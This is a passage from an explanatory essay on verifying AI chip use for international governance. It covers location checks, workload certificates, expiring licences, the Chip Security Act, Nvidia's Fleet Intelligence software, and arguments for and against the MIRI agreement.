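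Mechanisms that report on workloads are harder to build. An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates that chips could produce for each job. The operator would declare whether the job was training or inference and where the model and data were stored, and protected software would check the declaration. Inspectors would still need to confirm that no large job had run without a certificate.

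Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work.

A licence that expires would let a government withdraw a chip after its sale. The chip would need a new signed permit after a certain date or amount of work, and without one it would slow down or stop. In one design, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal speed. Another spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most

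10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

of an H100's transistors. The space is therefore affordable, but designers have not shown that the circuits would withstand a state with the chip in its laboratory.

Throttling can also apply to the links between chips. One proposal would limit them to less than 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved group, compared with up to 900 gigabytes a second between H100s in the same server. That would obstruct an ordinary large training run, but the obstruction would weaken as distributed training methods improve.

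| State in late 2026 | Mechanisms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Nvidia's location software; operation counters; proof that a recent chip is genuine | Largely dependent on the owner's cooperation |
| Prototype | Location checks by timing replies; tools that tell training from other work | Little testing on a large scale or against evasion |
| Proposal | Expiring licences; tamper-proof meters; certificates for whole clusters; limits on links | No working version that could resist a state |

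*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms an international treaty needs most are the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2035, around when AI Futures Project thinks China might begin to make advanced chips on a large scale with its own machines.

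Governments might save time by adding a secure processor to existing chips and sealing both in a tamper-proof case, though they would first have to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States is moving towards a much more modest form of tracking. Eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that it would make chipmakers include location verification before export. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that no longer made location technology compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That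 version didn't require a remote off-switch either.

Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require some mechanism for detecting diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text to show that regular audits would satisfy this requirement, even without a location signal. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill doesn't require the audits to be unannounced, so an owner who knows the date could move chips back for the day.

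The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking is feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototype location checks already run on H100s.

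Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects data from chips in a customer's data centre, including their location. When Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, installation was optional and the software couldn't disable a chip. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia later required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

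On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable and that the software can't show who is using a rented chip. The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time. Even if they were all B200s, they would make up only about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia also promised inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it named no penalties for customers who don't comply.

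A few days later the bill cleared its last committee. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The chip bill was not yet law in early December, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The bill and Nvidia's rule are both much narrower than the MIRI agreement. They apply to chips abroad, not to the much larger number in the United States, and they are meant to show where a chip is, not what it is doing. They could still provide part of what a wider regime would need. Barnett says location checks would have to be always on, because a check that an owner can turn off can't prove that a chip hasn't moved.

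### Objections and replies

A system that can locate and restrict the world's AI chips would give its operators a great deal of power. Under the MIRI agreement, two governments would decide who may train which AI systems, and other members would have no vote unless those two gave them one. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal authority and openness as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because the agreement would concentrate power now to prevent a concentration that might never arise.

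Remote off-switches make the problem worse, since few states would want computers that a foreign government can disable. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

The agreement is also intrusive. Inspectors could examine training data, which may include medical records or trade secrets, and governments would question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues point to precedents, such as the two inspectors American regulators station at every commercial nuclear power plant, and say that inspectors under the agreement would examine data on site without taking copies. This is a good defense of inspecting facilities, but a weaker one of monitoring researchers, whose right to publish is also at stake. Scher and colleagues note that American courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately developed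 nuclear knowledge as secret from the start.

The plan would disrupt ordinary computing less than its scale suggests, because few individuals own 16 H100s and most other computers fall outside it. But the definition of an AI chip may include any hardware that can be repurposed for AI. About 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards equal 16 H100s by official performance rating, so an animation studio or a large gaming café could end up on the register. The technical body could grant exceptions or change the threshold, but raising it would leave larger clusters unmonitored, and lowering it would cover more people with no interest in AI.

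Some states would refuse inspection, especially of military data centres. The agreement allows less invasive checks at sensitive sites, offers members access to chips, and provides for sanctions against states that stay out. Barnett adds that satellite images, power supplies and sales records could reveal some hidden sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. If all this failed, members could try to disrupt a forbidden project, and Barnett accepts that this might take military force. He thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would be willing to enforce the rules. But a state that doesn't share their fears would probably see an attack on its data centre as an act of war.

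All of these drawbacks are easier to accept if the danger is great enough, and many people doubt that it is. Horowitz and Kahn, for instance, consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Those respondents were a minority, and opinions about an unprecedented event are weak evidence either way.

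The size of the danger is also only part of the calculation. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without an agreement, r the fraction of that chance the agreement would remove, L the loss from a catastrophe, and C the agreement's total cost, including any new dangers it creates. It is worth having if

p × r × L > C

Scher and colleagues discuss p and L at length but concede that r is hard to predict. If secret projects can train on a thousand hidden chips, r may be small even when p is large. But if L means extinction, it is so great that a modest r could be enough.

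Barnett's recommendations are less burdensome than the agreement. Governments could locate existing chips, fund monitoring research, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities without halting development. Someone who puts the danger at 1% might reasonably support these steps and still reject the ceiling on training. Their main reason to hesitate is that a chip register built as a precaution would also make it easier for a later government to impose restrictions for worse reasons.
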